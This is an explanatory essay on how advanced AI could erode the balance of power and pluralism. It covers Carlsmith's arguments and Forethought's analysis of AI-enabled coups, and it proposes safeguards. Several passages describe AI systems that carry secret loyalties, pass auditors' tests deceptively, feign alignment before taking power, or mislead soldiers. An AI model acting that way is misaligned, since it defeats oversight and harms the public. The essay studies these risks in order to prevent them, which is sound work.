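# Loss of pluralism and the balance of power under advanced AI

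## What keeps power divided today, and how AI could change that

A *balance of power* is a distribution of power in which no single actor can override all the others. The phrase comes from diplomacy, where it describes rival states that check one another. It also applies within a country, to the president, parliament, courts, army and taxpayers. *Pluralism* is a more demanding condition, in which people and groups with different values each keep enough power and protection to live by them. For example, five equally armed dictatorships would form a balance of power with very little pluralism.

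Within a state, power stays divided because rulers need other people. Soldiers have to fight, officials have to carry out decrees, workers have to produce something to tax, and in a democracy voters have to re-elect the government. Any of these groups can refuse. A ruler who has subdued everyone at home still faces foreign armies, trading partners whose goods the country needs and, in several cases, nuclear weapons that would make conquest suicidal. Some researchers worry that advanced AI could remove both the domestic and the foreign limits, even if it works exactly as its owner intends.

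### The distribution of power in 2026

No country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, no company earns as much as 1%, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies. These figures come from *Extreme power concentration*, a profile that Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar wrote for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

The first figure needs a small correction, because the American share of world GDP is slightly more than 25% at market exchange rates. FocusEconomics, a forecasting firm, puts American GDP at $32.1 trillion in 2026, and the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output at $126.3 trillion. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, the same $32.1 trillion is only about 14% of world output. Market rates better measure what a country can buy abroad, including computer chips, while purchasing power parity better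 measures how many soldiers and engineers it can pay at home. The company figure, if anything, overstates how large companies are relative to the world economy. Hadshar's example is Walmart, whose revenue of $680 billion equals about 0.6% of world GDP, but revenue includes the cost of what Walmart bought from its suppliers.

Power is already very unequal. Over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, according to 80,000 Hours, while the three richest men together own around $1 trillion. Democracy is also declining. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the V-Dem Institute's yearly survey, counts 2.2 billion people in democracies at the end of 2025, or 26% of the world's population, down from 50% in 2005. These shares depend heavily on how one classifies a few very populous countries, above all India, which V-Dem counts as an autocracy. The split by number of countries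 is nearly even, with 87 democracies and 92 autocracies.

The AI industry is more concentrated than the world economy. According to Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. But a large market share falls short of the power to override everyone else. Nvidia depends on TSMC to make its chips, and both depend on governments that could regulate them or take them over.

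### What the institutions rest on

*Liberalism*, meaning the political tradition rather than the American party label, stands for individual rights, tolerance and limited government. Liberal societies divide power through competitive elections, separate legislatures and courts, federalism, a free press, private property, independent associations, civilian control of the army and competition law. V-Dem uses similar criteria to classify democracies. An electoral democracy has free, fair and recurring elections with universal suffrage and room for parties to compete. A liberal democracy also has the rule of law, equal civil liberties, and a legislature and judiciary that effectively constrain the executive. Only 7% of people live in a liberal democracy. Nord and colleagues no longer count the United States as one, where they find that legislative constraints on the president fell by a third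 in 2025 while elections held steady.

Constitutional checks on power are rules, and they work only as long as enough people follow them. A supreme court commands no troops, so its ruling against a president takes effect only because officials and military officers obey it. For most of recorded history, rulers did not accept such checks. One long-standing explanation for why some eventually did is that they needed something from the people to whom they gave rights.

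Moritz von Knebel reviewed the literature on this answer in *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026) and considers the military version among the more convincing. States that fought with mass armies had to get large numbers of men to risk their lives and tax everyone else to pay for it. Rulers could promise them benefits after the war, and giving them the vote made that promise credible because they could remove a ruler who broke it. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws did come around the time of major wars.

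A second explanation is that industrial employers needed literate, skilled workers, which gave elites an interest in schooling the poor and gave skilled workers bargaining power. Von Knebel notes that this explanation is incomplete, because a single factory owner had little reason to support an investment that took decades to pay off and whose gains spread across the whole economy. Another explanation is that the rich have less to lose from democracy under some economic conditions. If incomes become more equal, a poor majority has less reason to vote for drastic redistribution, and if wealth can be moved abroad, governments cannot tax it very heavily anyway. Oil reserves cannot be moved, which may be why the Gulf monarchies grew rich without becoming democratic.

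The evidence is weaker for the popular American idea that privately owned guns restrain governments. Across countries, researchers find little correlation between private gun ownership and democracy. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 but still needed NATO's air forces to remove Muammar al-Qaddafi.

Evidence from the ancient world suggests that the cost of weapons affects who holds power. Bronze was expensive and elites could control its supply, whereas iron was cheap and abundant, so more people could arm themselves with it. Castañeda Garza (2026), in *When technology levels*, tested whether iron also went with more equal wealth, using a database of Gini coefficients for ancient settlements. The coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone owns the same, to 1, where one owner has everything. Within the same locality, iron was associated with a Gini about 0.07 to 0.10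 lower. Bronze, the plough, cavalry and writing were not associated with any difference. The results are exploratory, come mostly from the Iron Age Mediterranean and Britain, and concern wealth, which is only a rough proxy for political power.

Democracy might survive the loss of its material supports, because institutions can outlive the reasons for their creation. The United States ended its military draft in 1973 and remained a liberal democracy, on V-Dem's classification, for about fifty years afterwards. During those years, however, the government still needed army volunteers, a large civil service and workers' taxes. No modern democracy has lost all these dependencies at once, and von Knebel concedes that the historical record is short and the samples small.

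### Replacing the people a ruler needs

Advanced AI makes it conceivable that everything keeping power divided today could be lost at once. Large undertakings have always required many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Each of those people can quit, strike, leak documents or refuse an order, so their leaders have to keep them roughly content with what they are doing. Someone who owned enough capable AI systems could carry out large undertakings without having to keep a workforce content.

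AI would affect each group's power differently. A government with automated weapons would not have to share power with soldiers in return for their fighting, and the weapons might fire on a crowd that conscripts would spare. AI systems would replace officials who might have objected to drafting orders, processing taxes or watching for dissent. If companies no longer needed workers, strikes would lose their force. A government that drew most of its revenue from a few AI companies would also have less financial reason to keep its population healthy and educated. Citizens might still vote, but somebody with authority over the police and the army has to honour the result. Stead and Hobbs also include the generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials on whom even dictators rely and who sometimes depose them. Company boards and senior executives play a similar part in business.

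AI might also help autocracies by making it easier to process information centrally. Soviet planners failed partly because no central office could process the information that a modern economy generates. Von Knebel thinks that, of the advantages democracies have, their advantage in handling information is the most likely to disappear.

Some developments would help keep power divided. Cheap autonomous drones may spread to groups outside government, which would give rulers a new reason to appease the public but also lead to more violence. Competition among AI companies could give everyone access to similar systems, and people may move into work that complements AI, as they did after earlier waves of automation. The timing of automation is also uncertain. In a 2023 survey that 80,000 Hours cites, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply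 than humans by 2047, but they put the same odds on full automation of human labour only by 2116. These dates matter less than they appear to, because a ruler could become much less dependent on the public by automating only the army, the police and the more important parts of the civil service.

### Turning a short lead into a large one

Between states, and between companies, the worry is how fast AI could advance. *Superintelligence* is AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. An *intelligence explosion* is very fast AI progress that happens when AI does the research that improves AI, because better systems do better research, which yields still better systems. This loop speeds up if each improvement makes the next one easier, and slows down if the remaining problems get harder faster than the AI systems get better at research.

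An intelligence explosion could upset the balance between developers by turning a small lead in time into a large lead in capability. Suppose two developers are six months apart and the capability of their systems, on some measure, doubles every year. The leader's systems are then about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If an intelligence explosion then cuts the leader's doubling time to one month, its systems will have doubled in capability six times by the time the follower reaches the same starting point. They will be 64 times as capable as the follower's, although the developers are still six months apart. If progress later levels off, the follower will reach the same level six months after the leader, so the leader gains a lasting advantage only if it uses that time to do something the follower cannot undo.

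A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for an actor to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) likewise require that the actor be able to secure its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and hold the position indefinitely. The standard is high. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not dictate terms to the Soviet Union or keep its monopoly.

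It is doubtful that AI could meet the standard, mainly because of those same weapons. Patell and Guest point out that the leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. In practice, it would have to find or disable nearly all of an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or shoot down almost everything they fired, with little chance to rehearse. Superintelligent systems might design new weapons, cyberattacks and influence operations that make this possible, but nobody knows. Fear of such an advantage could itself be dangerous, since a rival that expects to lose its sovereignty may attack first. A country might also try to meet the standard without a confrontation, by outgrowing the rest of the world economically.

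If one actor did prevail, the result could be a *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the term as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine. States could in principle create one by agreement, without anyone having gained a decisive advantage. A singleton ends the balance of power by definition. Pluralism could survive under a benign singleton that left room for many ways of life, but they would depend on its permission.

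The risk in that dependence is that a bad outcome could become permanent. Bostrom observes that when a state adopts ruinous policies today, its competitors overtake it, some of its people emigrate, foreign powers may intervene, and better-run countries give reformers a model. None of these correctives would work on a singleton that had gone wrong. Dictators also die, but AI systems could keep enforcing their wishes after their deaths. *Lock-in* is a state of affairs in which a distribution of power or a set of values can no longer change.

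### Two neighbouring concerns

Much of the writing on AI risk concerns a different danger, that an AI system takes power for itself. Such a takeover would be a failure of *alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue the goals it is meant to pursue. Alignment does not determine whose goals those are. In an invented scenario in the 80,000 Hours profile, a company called Apex AI supplies a powerful government council with advisory systems that quietly steer the council's decisions in Apex's favour. If Apex's executives wanted this, the systems are aligned with them and the problem is human. If the systems had acquired aims that nobody at Apex chose, the same events would be an AI takeover. Real cases could involve both problems.

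Stead and Hobbs reserve the term "extreme AI-driven power concentration" for cases in which a small group disempowers most people and entrenches its position so deeply that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Ordinary inequality, however severe, does not meet this definition. Standard Oil once refined most of the oil in the United States, but the Supreme Court could still order its breakup in 1911 and expect the ruling to hold.

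People who take the prospect of entrenched power seriously have drawn different conclusions. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about advanced AI, argues for keeping power divided. Tom Davidson and other researchers at Forethought warn of an *AI-enabled coup*, in which one person or a small group uses advanced AI to seize state power illegitimately. Others make a case for letting one actor gain a decisive advantage, arguing that a world of superintelligent rivals might be even more dangerous.

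## Joe Carlsmith's case for keeping power divided

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and shaped much of the early thinking about AI risk, expects an AI system to improve itself rapidly, overpower everyone and rearrange all the matter and energy it can reach to suit its goals. He thinks that if those goals were even slightly wrong, the future would contain almost nothing of worth. In *An even deeper atheism* (January 2024), Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to people. Their values also differ from one another's, so giving one person that much power might be almost as bad. The danger would then come partly from anyone having that much power, not only from the values of AI systems.

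### Would a human dictator be any better?

*Value fragility* is the claim that slightly different sets of values lead to very different futures when someone pursues them with enormous power and skill. Yudkowsky illustrates this by imagining AIs that each lack one human value. An AI that shared every human value except the dislike of boredom might fill the future with one excellent experience repeated forever. An AI that lacked only a concern for contact with reality might keep everyone in pleasant simulations. An AI that lacked only a concern for consciousness might build a thriving civilisation in which nobody feels anything.

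The closest thing to a formal argument for fragility builds on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people start optimising for it. Researchers call the relevant version *extremal Goodhart*. Suppose an AI's values and the right values rank all familiar options in roughly the same order. A weak optimiser choosing among those options does fairly well by both standards. A superintelligence searches a far larger space, and most of the options there are unlike the ones on which the two rankings agreed. The option it picks scores as high as possible on its own values, but that score no longer indicates how good the option is by the right ones. One should expect the result to be about as good by the right values as an option chosen at random, and a random arrangement of matter contains nothing that people care about.

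Carlsmith applies this to people. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In the long run, somebody or something will optimise the future very hard for one set of values.
2. Under that much optimisation, a small difference in values makes the result nearly worthless to those who do not share them exactly.
3. People differ in their values, and would still differ after thinking them over carefully.
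4. Most people, given total power, would therefore produce futures that most others find nearly worthless.

People's values clearly differ. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept a universe of repeated bliss or lifelike simulations, outcomes that Yudkowsky treats as ruinous. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, agree on most everyday questions. But with unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians might leave it empty. The blogger Scott Alexander compares moral systems to train lines that share a track from San Francisco to Oakland and then split toward Richmond and Warm Springs. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families, and two complete egoists have conflicting goals no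 matter how similar their minds are.

Carlsmith writes that nobody has yet defended the convenient hypothesis that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. The hypothesis fits particularly badly with Yudkowsky's argument that reality corrects false beliefs through failed predictions but does not correct goals in the same way. Yudkowsky therefore expects AI systems to drift towards strange goals as they reflect, and the same argument seems to apply to humans.

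Carlsmith does not accept the conclusion as it stands. Taken to its extreme, the reasoning would lead each person to trust nobody else, and not even their own future self, because a book or a love affair might change their values by tomorrow. This is the "deeper atheism" of the title. He thinks many people would do far better with total power than an AI that turned everything into paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal.

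The argument's weakest step is the claim that small differences in values lead to worthless results. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, points out that Yudkowsky's examples involve very particular kinds of small difference. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but software that learns to generate faces hardly ever leaves out the nose. Carlsmith agrees that the argument needs a better account of when and why two sets of values stop agreeing. If small differences do make the results worthless, no human is safe to put in charge. But if people are similar enough to trust one another with total power, an AI trained on human behaviour might be similar enough too. The argument for dividing power would then have to rest on the older worry about cruel or selfish rulers.

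Laws, elections, incentives and the threat of force let people live together without agreeing on values, because they keep anyone from gaining the power to impose their ideal world on the rest. Carlsmith therefore suggests thinking of AI alignment more as a problem about the balance of power than as one about values.

He adds that this is limited comfort, since AI may destroy the balance. Avoiding a dictator is also not enough. A world of rival AI systems, some making paperclips and others staples or thumbtacks, would have no dictator and perhaps no living humans. People who care about good outcomes need enough hard power to protect those outcomes. If humans had nothing to trade and no means of defence, the AI systems might settle on a peaceful balance of power among themselves that excluded humans.

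### The humans who like paperclips

Carlsmith (2024), in *Being nicer than Clippy*, asks how agents with different values ought to treat one another. Clippy is a nickname for a hypothetical AI that makes paperclips. People who worry about such an AI usually conflate two fears. One is that it will kill people, steal their property and overthrow their governments. The other is that its values will shape the future, leaving very little that humans care about.

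To isolate the fear about the future, Carlsmith imagines a sect of humans who love paperclips, which arose in the 1960s and has been growing ever since. Its members are kind, cooperative and law-abiding, and they use their own money to make paperclips, which they stack in their garages and backyards. A liberal society would leave them alone as long as they harm nobody, just as it does people who collect stamps, listen to noise music or watch bad television. Carlsmith calls a wish to control what others do within their own sphere a "meddling preference". Utilitarians are prone to such preferences, because anyone who wants the world to contain as much happiness as possible will object if someone's backyard could contain more.

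The sect's members are cleverer, more productive and better coordinated than other people, who grow richer through voluntary, fully informed trade with them. Within a few decades the sect is on course to hold more power than all other groups combined, and Carlsmith stipulates that it will go on respecting everyone's rights. Other people keep secure backyards, very large by today's standards, but the sect turns most of the future's resources, which might include some twenty billion galaxies, into paperclips.

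Carlsmith thinks that this would be a catastrophic waste. Still, the sect has killed nobody and stolen nothing, and distant galaxies never belonged to humanity. He distinguishes three ways of acting towards agents with different values:

- *Defending boundaries* against those who kill, steal or overthrow institutions. This can justify force.
- *Competing within boundaries*, as when two countries race to settle uninhabited land. This does not justify force in the same way.
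- *Breaking boundaries* to get more of what one prefers, which makes one the aggressor.

By this standard, a group that seized the world to keep it from people with worse values would be an aggressor, however good its own values were. Carlsmith warns that the more differences in values people accept as grounds for violence, the more they invite violence or uniformity, and probably violence to impose uniformity.

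Where the boundaries lie is open to dispute. Nobody may torture a child in a private living room, and Carlsmith would apply the same rule to digital minds on home computers. He is undecided on whether a government could tax rich paperclip makers to help poor staple makers. One commenter asked how consensual the sect's trades would be if other people could foresee the outcome and opposed it. The thought experiment also assumes away the serious practical problem of how anyone could know that a group with most of the power would keep obeying the law.

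Carlsmith would extend this tolerance to AI systems that deserve moral concern. The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that humanity should keep its options open. It can always share power with AI systems later, but if it shares power now and then discovers that this was a moral mistake, it may control too little of the universe to correct it. Carlsmith replied that the same reasoning would let a small team of AI programmers empower only themselves, and include the rest of humanity later if they decided they should. Wei Dai answered that the cases differ because other people would distrust and resist such a team, and because small groups have a poor record of solving moral questions by themselves.

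### When one side is much stronger

Tolerance has practical advantages too. Secure boundaries save resources that people would otherwise spend on conflict, and free societies attract talent. Many European scientists, Germans among them, worked on the Manhattan Project rather than for the Nazis. But these benefits arise mostly between parties of comparable power, who can gain from each other's cooperation and have reason to fear each other's hostility. Yudkowsky expects this balance to disappear once superintelligence exists. He thinks either the AI systems will have all the power or, by some miracle, humans will.

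Carlsmith replies that there may be crucial stages along the way when humans and AI systems still have comparable power, at least in expectation. During those stages, the prospect of a fair settlement could give AI systems a reason to work with humans, and both sides might avoid having to trust a single dominant power. He leaves the details for another time. The difficulty is that the settlement would have to hold after power was no longer comparable, and superintelligent systems might eventually need nothing from humans.

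Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a related doubt in a comment on Carlsmith's essay, suggesting that cooperation may be worthwhile only while technology is immature. A person who wants allies has to be charming or share the gains, whereas an AI could copy itself, or take over its rivals' chips and run more copies there. Very few people can act sincere for years and then betray their friends as soon as it benefits them, but an AI might do so easily. Byrnes also wondered how one AI could prove its intentions to another. Carl Shulman, another researcher, suggested that the two could jointly build a third AI to carry out their deal and take turns handing it resources in small steps. This might secure a bargain between AI systems, but humans who could not inspect the third AI would still have to trust it.

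In a comment under *An even deeper atheism*, Matthew Barnett made nearly the opposite objection, that people fear agents with different values too much. Barnett accepts that humans would probably fare badly if every powerful agent were indifferent to them, but argues that many people seem to believe the stronger claim that each new powerful agent with different values makes existing people worse off. If that were true, and humans also differ in their values, population growth should be bad for everyone already alive. Each person would have a larger share of the power on an Earth of 800 million than on one of 8 billion, but Barnett doubts that people would be better off, because larger populations bring more innovation and trade. Barnett is similarly unworried by a world of 80 billion human-level agents of which 90% are AI systems, or by one in which 8 billion people live alongside 8 billion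 AI systems that are each nine times as powerful as a person. Humans would hold about a tenth of the power in both worlds.

Barnett's objection succeeds against anyone who treats different values as dangerous in themselves. It is weaker against the case for a balance of power, because new humans start with very little power, grow up within an existing culture and do not act as a bloc. Barnett concedes that things could go very badly if the AI systems were warlike, stood outside human culture or naturally formed a coalition against humans. A coalition with nine-tenths of the power could override everyone else.

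Carlsmith concedes that a society could respect property and pass its laws democratically while love, joy, beauty and even consciousness disappeared. Conscious beings might gradually lose their property, die or fail to compete, without anyone breaking the law. Preventing this requires that those who care about such things have enough power to preserve them. It is a separate question whether they could keep that power in a competitive world.

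### Whether good values can survive competition

Carlsmith, who has since joined the AI company Anthropic, addressed that question in a public talk in San Francisco in July 2025. He expects that AI will eventually outcompete human workers at almost every job. Human values could survive this if AI systems worked on people's behalf, as a hired guard protects a family that could not protect itself. But good values might lose influence even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

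Some competition leaves every participant worse off than they need to be. In an arms race, both countries would prefer smaller arsenals and more money for other things. Groups that race to settle space may use up resources that all of them would rather save. Coordination can solve such problems. It is often difficult, but no participant wants the waste for its own sake, and better technology may make it easier to reach agreements that everyone can rely on.

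Coordination does not help if competition favours agents with worse values and those agents like the result. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a reason to think that agents with good values would not be at this disadvantage. His *strategy-stealing assumption* holds that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-term influence, a group of humans with similar resources could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount. If unaligned AI controlled 1% of the world's resources and humans controlled 99%, the humans could divide into 99 groups, each as well equipped as the AI, and copy what it does. By symmetry, they should expect to end up with 99% of the influence, and they could decide later how to use it.

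Carlsmith's main counterexample is a "locust", an agent that values growth and consumption for their own sake. A locust would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, whereas someone who wants the galaxy in order to make paperclips, or to fill it with happy people, would not. If speed decides who gets the resources, these other agents cannot copy the strategy without destroying what they were competing for. Paperclip makers would gladly agree to stop burning galaxies, but they have nothing to offer locusts in such a treaty, because locusts do not see the burning as a loss.

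Good values may have other disadvantages. Some people will not lie, exploit or tyrannise, even when it would help them win. Human bodies are fragile, so an AI could threaten people with a plague that would not affect machines. Simple ideologies may spread more easily than subtle values, and reckless agents may act while careful ones are still thinking. Carlsmith also warns against relying on the past success of liberal societies, because a century or so of experience covers few of the possible political systems.

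The locust problem may be smaller than it looks. When asked, Carlsmith admitted that singling out one troublesome set of values is slightly unfair. Some people he knows also expect that all spacecraft will approach the same maximum speed and that whoever settles a galaxy first will be able to defend it with few resources. One commenter put the chance that defence has the advantage at about 80%, and guessed that ignoring locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. A locust world might also contain some good things, since locusts would have to be highly intelligent to win, and intelligent agents may turn out to be conscious. Carlsmith still thinks the chance that such a world would be terrible is high enough that nobody should simply let it happen.

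Carlsmith considers restricting competition as a remedy. A society could forbid the creation of locust-like agents, or limit space settlement, reproduction, technological progress and military build-up so that no such agent could grow too strong. The idea frightens him, and he compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. The enforcers would have to watch for outside rivals, factions in their own ranks and gradual changes in their own values, ideally without stopping all growth and learning. They might fail, or succeed by creating a totalitarian or stagnant society. Carlsmith warns that people who favour more control tend to picture their preferred version of it and may get a different one.

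He nevertheless concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of restriction, at least on locust-like values. When an audience member compared this to liberal democracies' targeted limits on markets, he largely agreed. But a government can usually correct its mistakes in regulating markets, while an authority that overlooked one group of locusts might not get a second chance. It would therefore need to monitor everyone, even in private, and overpower anyone it found breaking the rules. Scott Alexander has imagined a benevolent superintelligence in this role, a "Gardener" for the whole universe. Carlsmith is much warier of such power and wrote about the dangers of excessive control in *When "yang" goes wrong*. Even if many states ran the authority together, it would still be a singleton, and any remaining checks on power would have to operate inside it.

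## How a small group could use AI to take over a state

Between 1950 and 2010, soldiers and other elites seized power in more than 200 coups. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Anyone planning a coup has to recruit people who will probably refuse and may raise the alarm. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could make these recruits unnecessary, so that a very small group, or even one person, could take over an established democracy.

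"AI-Enabled Coups", published in April 2025, discusses AI much more capable than any that existed then. Such AI would outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computer systems, and it could operate robots that replace soldiers and manual workers. Solving alignment would not remove the danger. Systems that only pretended to be aligned might still help a person take power and later take it for themselves.

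### Whom the AI obeys and who can use it

An AI workforce has a *singular loyalty* when it openly obeys one leader, or a few, above the law and the institutions it serves. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officials are buying robots to replace human soldiers as tensions with a rival power rise. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, wants the robots to obey presidential orders. The hurried developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. The robots will then carry out some illegal orders, possibly including orders that amount to a coup.

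A *secret loyalty* is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one actor's interests. A human spy can do similar harm, but copies of a single compromised AI system can make up a company's entire workforce. Officials, employees or foreign hackers might insert such a loyalty, though the head of a leading AI company would be best placed to do it. Experiments have shown that hidden dispositions can survive some safety checks, although *AI-Enabled Coups* describes the deceptions of early 2025 as crude and easy to find.

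Even if armies never deployed autonomous weapons, a few people might gain exclusive access to AI that helps them seize power. The number of leading developers could shrink as training costs rise, as the first company to automate its research pulls ahead, or if a government merges the main projects for security. Access could also narrow inside each company. Many employees can use the strongest models today because they need them for their research. Once AI does the research, a company could reserve its most dangerous models for senior executives, and heads of state could demand access on grounds of national security.

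People with such access could hack military robots, many of which would share the same weaknesses if one company's AI had designed most of them. They could also have automated factories build drones, with no human workers to leak the plan. They might not even need robots. In another scenario, a group of officers hacks the AI adviser that most of the army relies on and makes it tell everyone that the coup already has broad support. Real coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

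For now, competition between developers limits exclusive access. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are within a few months of one another in capabilities. This is reassuring only if progress continues at roughly its present pace, because in an intelligence explosion a few months' lead could become a very large gap in capabilities.

Each of these dangers makes the others worse. Executives whose AI staff openly obey them can order those staff to insert secret loyalties into the company's products. Exclusive access to the best research models would help them hide the loyalties from auditors with weaker AI. A head of state could ask a superhuman adviser how to get obedient systems into the army, and whether those systems are loyal enough to back a coup. Secret loyalties would in turn widen the gap in access, because a compromised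 system could do its best work for the people it secretly serves and give everyone else mediocre work and bad advice.

### From obedient staff to a disloyal army

The head of an AI company could combine all three in the following way:

1. The company trains an AI system to do its senior engineers' work and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but management argues that these would harm productivity.
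2. The system takes over more and more of the research, and the company lets go of the people who might have noticed or refused a suspicious order.
3. The chief executive orders the AI staff to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to the chief executive. The order may not even be illegal.
4. Each generation builds the loyalty into the next one and works hard to pass the auditors' tests.
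5. The company is now so far ahead that the armed forces use its AI to design and run their weapons. Nobody outside the company has the expertise to check it.
6. On the chief executive's order, the weapons turn on the government.

The decisive tampering happens in the third step, long before the armed forces begin their own checks. Even then, the chief executive succeeds only if employees accept being replaced, nobody alerts the authorities, and no competitor is close enough behind to inspect the systems or supply the army instead.

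A takeover of this kind also requires the armed forces to adopt AI quickly, but they usually buy new equipment slowly. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said she found this slowness more worrying than reassuring. A crisis can force the military to hurry, as when the Manhattan Project built the bomb in only four or five years because its leaders believed they were racing the Nazis. An army that has been slow to adopt AI will have little practice in vetting it when such a crisis comes.

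### How many workers, and for how long

Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a system that matches a human worker. Each copy would work all 8,760 hours in a year, about five times the perhaps 1,750 hours a full-time employee works. Together, the copies would be equivalent to 5 to 50 billion workers, compared with a human workforce of around 3.6 billion.

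The estimate assumes that each copy needs no more computing operations than a human brain does for the same work. Nobody knows whether AI will be that efficient by 2030, and the authors elsewhere say only "millions or billions" of copies. If a copy needed a hundred times as many operations as a brain, the company would have the equivalent of 50 to 500 million workers. For a coup, this difference might matter little, since the American armed forces have only about 1.3 million people on active duty. The supply of drones and robots could matter more, because copies in a data centre cannot occupy a capital city without them. The authors cite a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but robots still cannot match people at every physical task.

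Some researchers think a small group that used AI to take over a state could rule indefinitely. The coup's leader might need some human supporters at first, but could later replace even the closest of them with AI systems that would outlast the leader. Foreign states might still bring the regime down, unless its lead in AI had allowed it to dominate them too.

### Fewer people in the chain of command

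As an order to take an island passes down the ranks, officers at each level break it into smaller orders, until somebody steers a ship or fires a gun. Subordinates obey nearly all orders, but they can question a mistaken one, delay a reckless one and refuse one that is plainly unlawful. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) describes this independence as a safety valve that automation removes, starting with the lowest ranks.

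The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme has begun to replace human pilots, who could have refused an order, with drones, several of which are directed from a single crewed aircraft. A drone "mothership" automates more of the command. It receives a general instruction, such as suppressing the air defences in an area, and works out each drone's movements itself. More layers of command could be automated until only one person remained, at the top. The danger of a takeover would start to rise much earlier, because it depends on how few people or machines control a decisive share of the force.

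Countries with nuclear weapons have long had to manage overwhelming force in very few hands, and Torges takes three kinds of safeguard from them:

- *Integrity of command* ensures that weapons act only on genuine orders, for example by requiring secret codes.
- *Containment* limits how much of the force any one person or system can reach.
- *Soundness of command* checks the orders themselves, by requiring a second person's agreement or by letting subordinates refuse illegal ones.

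Commanders have good reason to want integrity and containment, which protect their control from hackers and faulty machines. They often resist soundness of command because it limits what they can do, and adopting it usually requires their consent. Yet it is the most important protection against a coup by the commander, because the commander's orders would be genuine.

Torges also considers heads of government more dangerous than company leaders. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, which Torges wrote as nonplus (2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23% if superintelligence arrives this century and developers solve alignment. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader allying with a leading AI company. Routes through a company leader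 come to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could see the threat and has the means to stop it. These figures come from guesses and a simple model whose inputs are also guesses, so the ranking of the routes is more informative than the percentages. The ranking suggests that the chief executive in the example above would probably need an ally in government.

### Safeguards that a leader might remove

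Many of Forethought's proposals would also limit the people at the top. Developers should train AI systems to put the law above any leader's orders and to refuse to help insert secret loyalties. No single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Armed forces should buy from several suppliers, and those suppliers should use AI from different projects so that no one project could compromise them all. Independent auditors should be able to examine a model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced it. Developers should also keep a digital fingerprint of each finished model to detect later tampering.

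The authors want developers to share access to powerful AI as widely as is safe. Strategic advice could be available to the public, or at least to every political party. Hacking tools should go first to people who defend important systems, and several government bodies should oversee weapons research. They advise against merging the leading AI projects into one unless other risks require it, though they acknowledge that a single project might be harder for foreign spies to penetrate and would face less pressure to race.

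It is hard to specify what it means for an AI system to obey the law. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a supreme court may each claim to have the law on their side. If AI systems always deferred to the court, the judges could stage a coup. If they followed the intentions of whoever wrote their rules, those people could stage one, and if they interpreted the rules for themselves, somebody might find a loophole. One recommendation, though not a complete solution, is to test both the rules and the AI systems on as many strange and controversial cases as possible.

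A leader determined to seize power could remove many of these safeguards. The authors reply that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and that other powerful people would resist losing their oversight. They also expect many leaders to be opportunists, who would seize power if it were easy but would not spend years preparing. Finally, nobody yet knows who will be in a position to stage a coup, so even powerful people have a reason to agree on limits now.

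The argument that safeguards can stop opportunists seems the most convincing. A government can pressure an AI supplier or change the law, and a leader who already expects to win has little reason to accept limits. But a safeguard that a determined dictator could dismantle in a year may still stop someone who would try to seize power only if they could do it quickly.

### Losing power without a coup

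Hadshar considers sudden power grabs somewhat less central than Davidson does, and told 80,000 Hours how most Americans could lose their political power without one. In this scenario, elections continue, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with help from big technology companies' AI systems, which favour people who approve of those companies. Hardly anyone has a job, so candidates compete to offer the best state benefits, and voters are content because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape much of what people believe.

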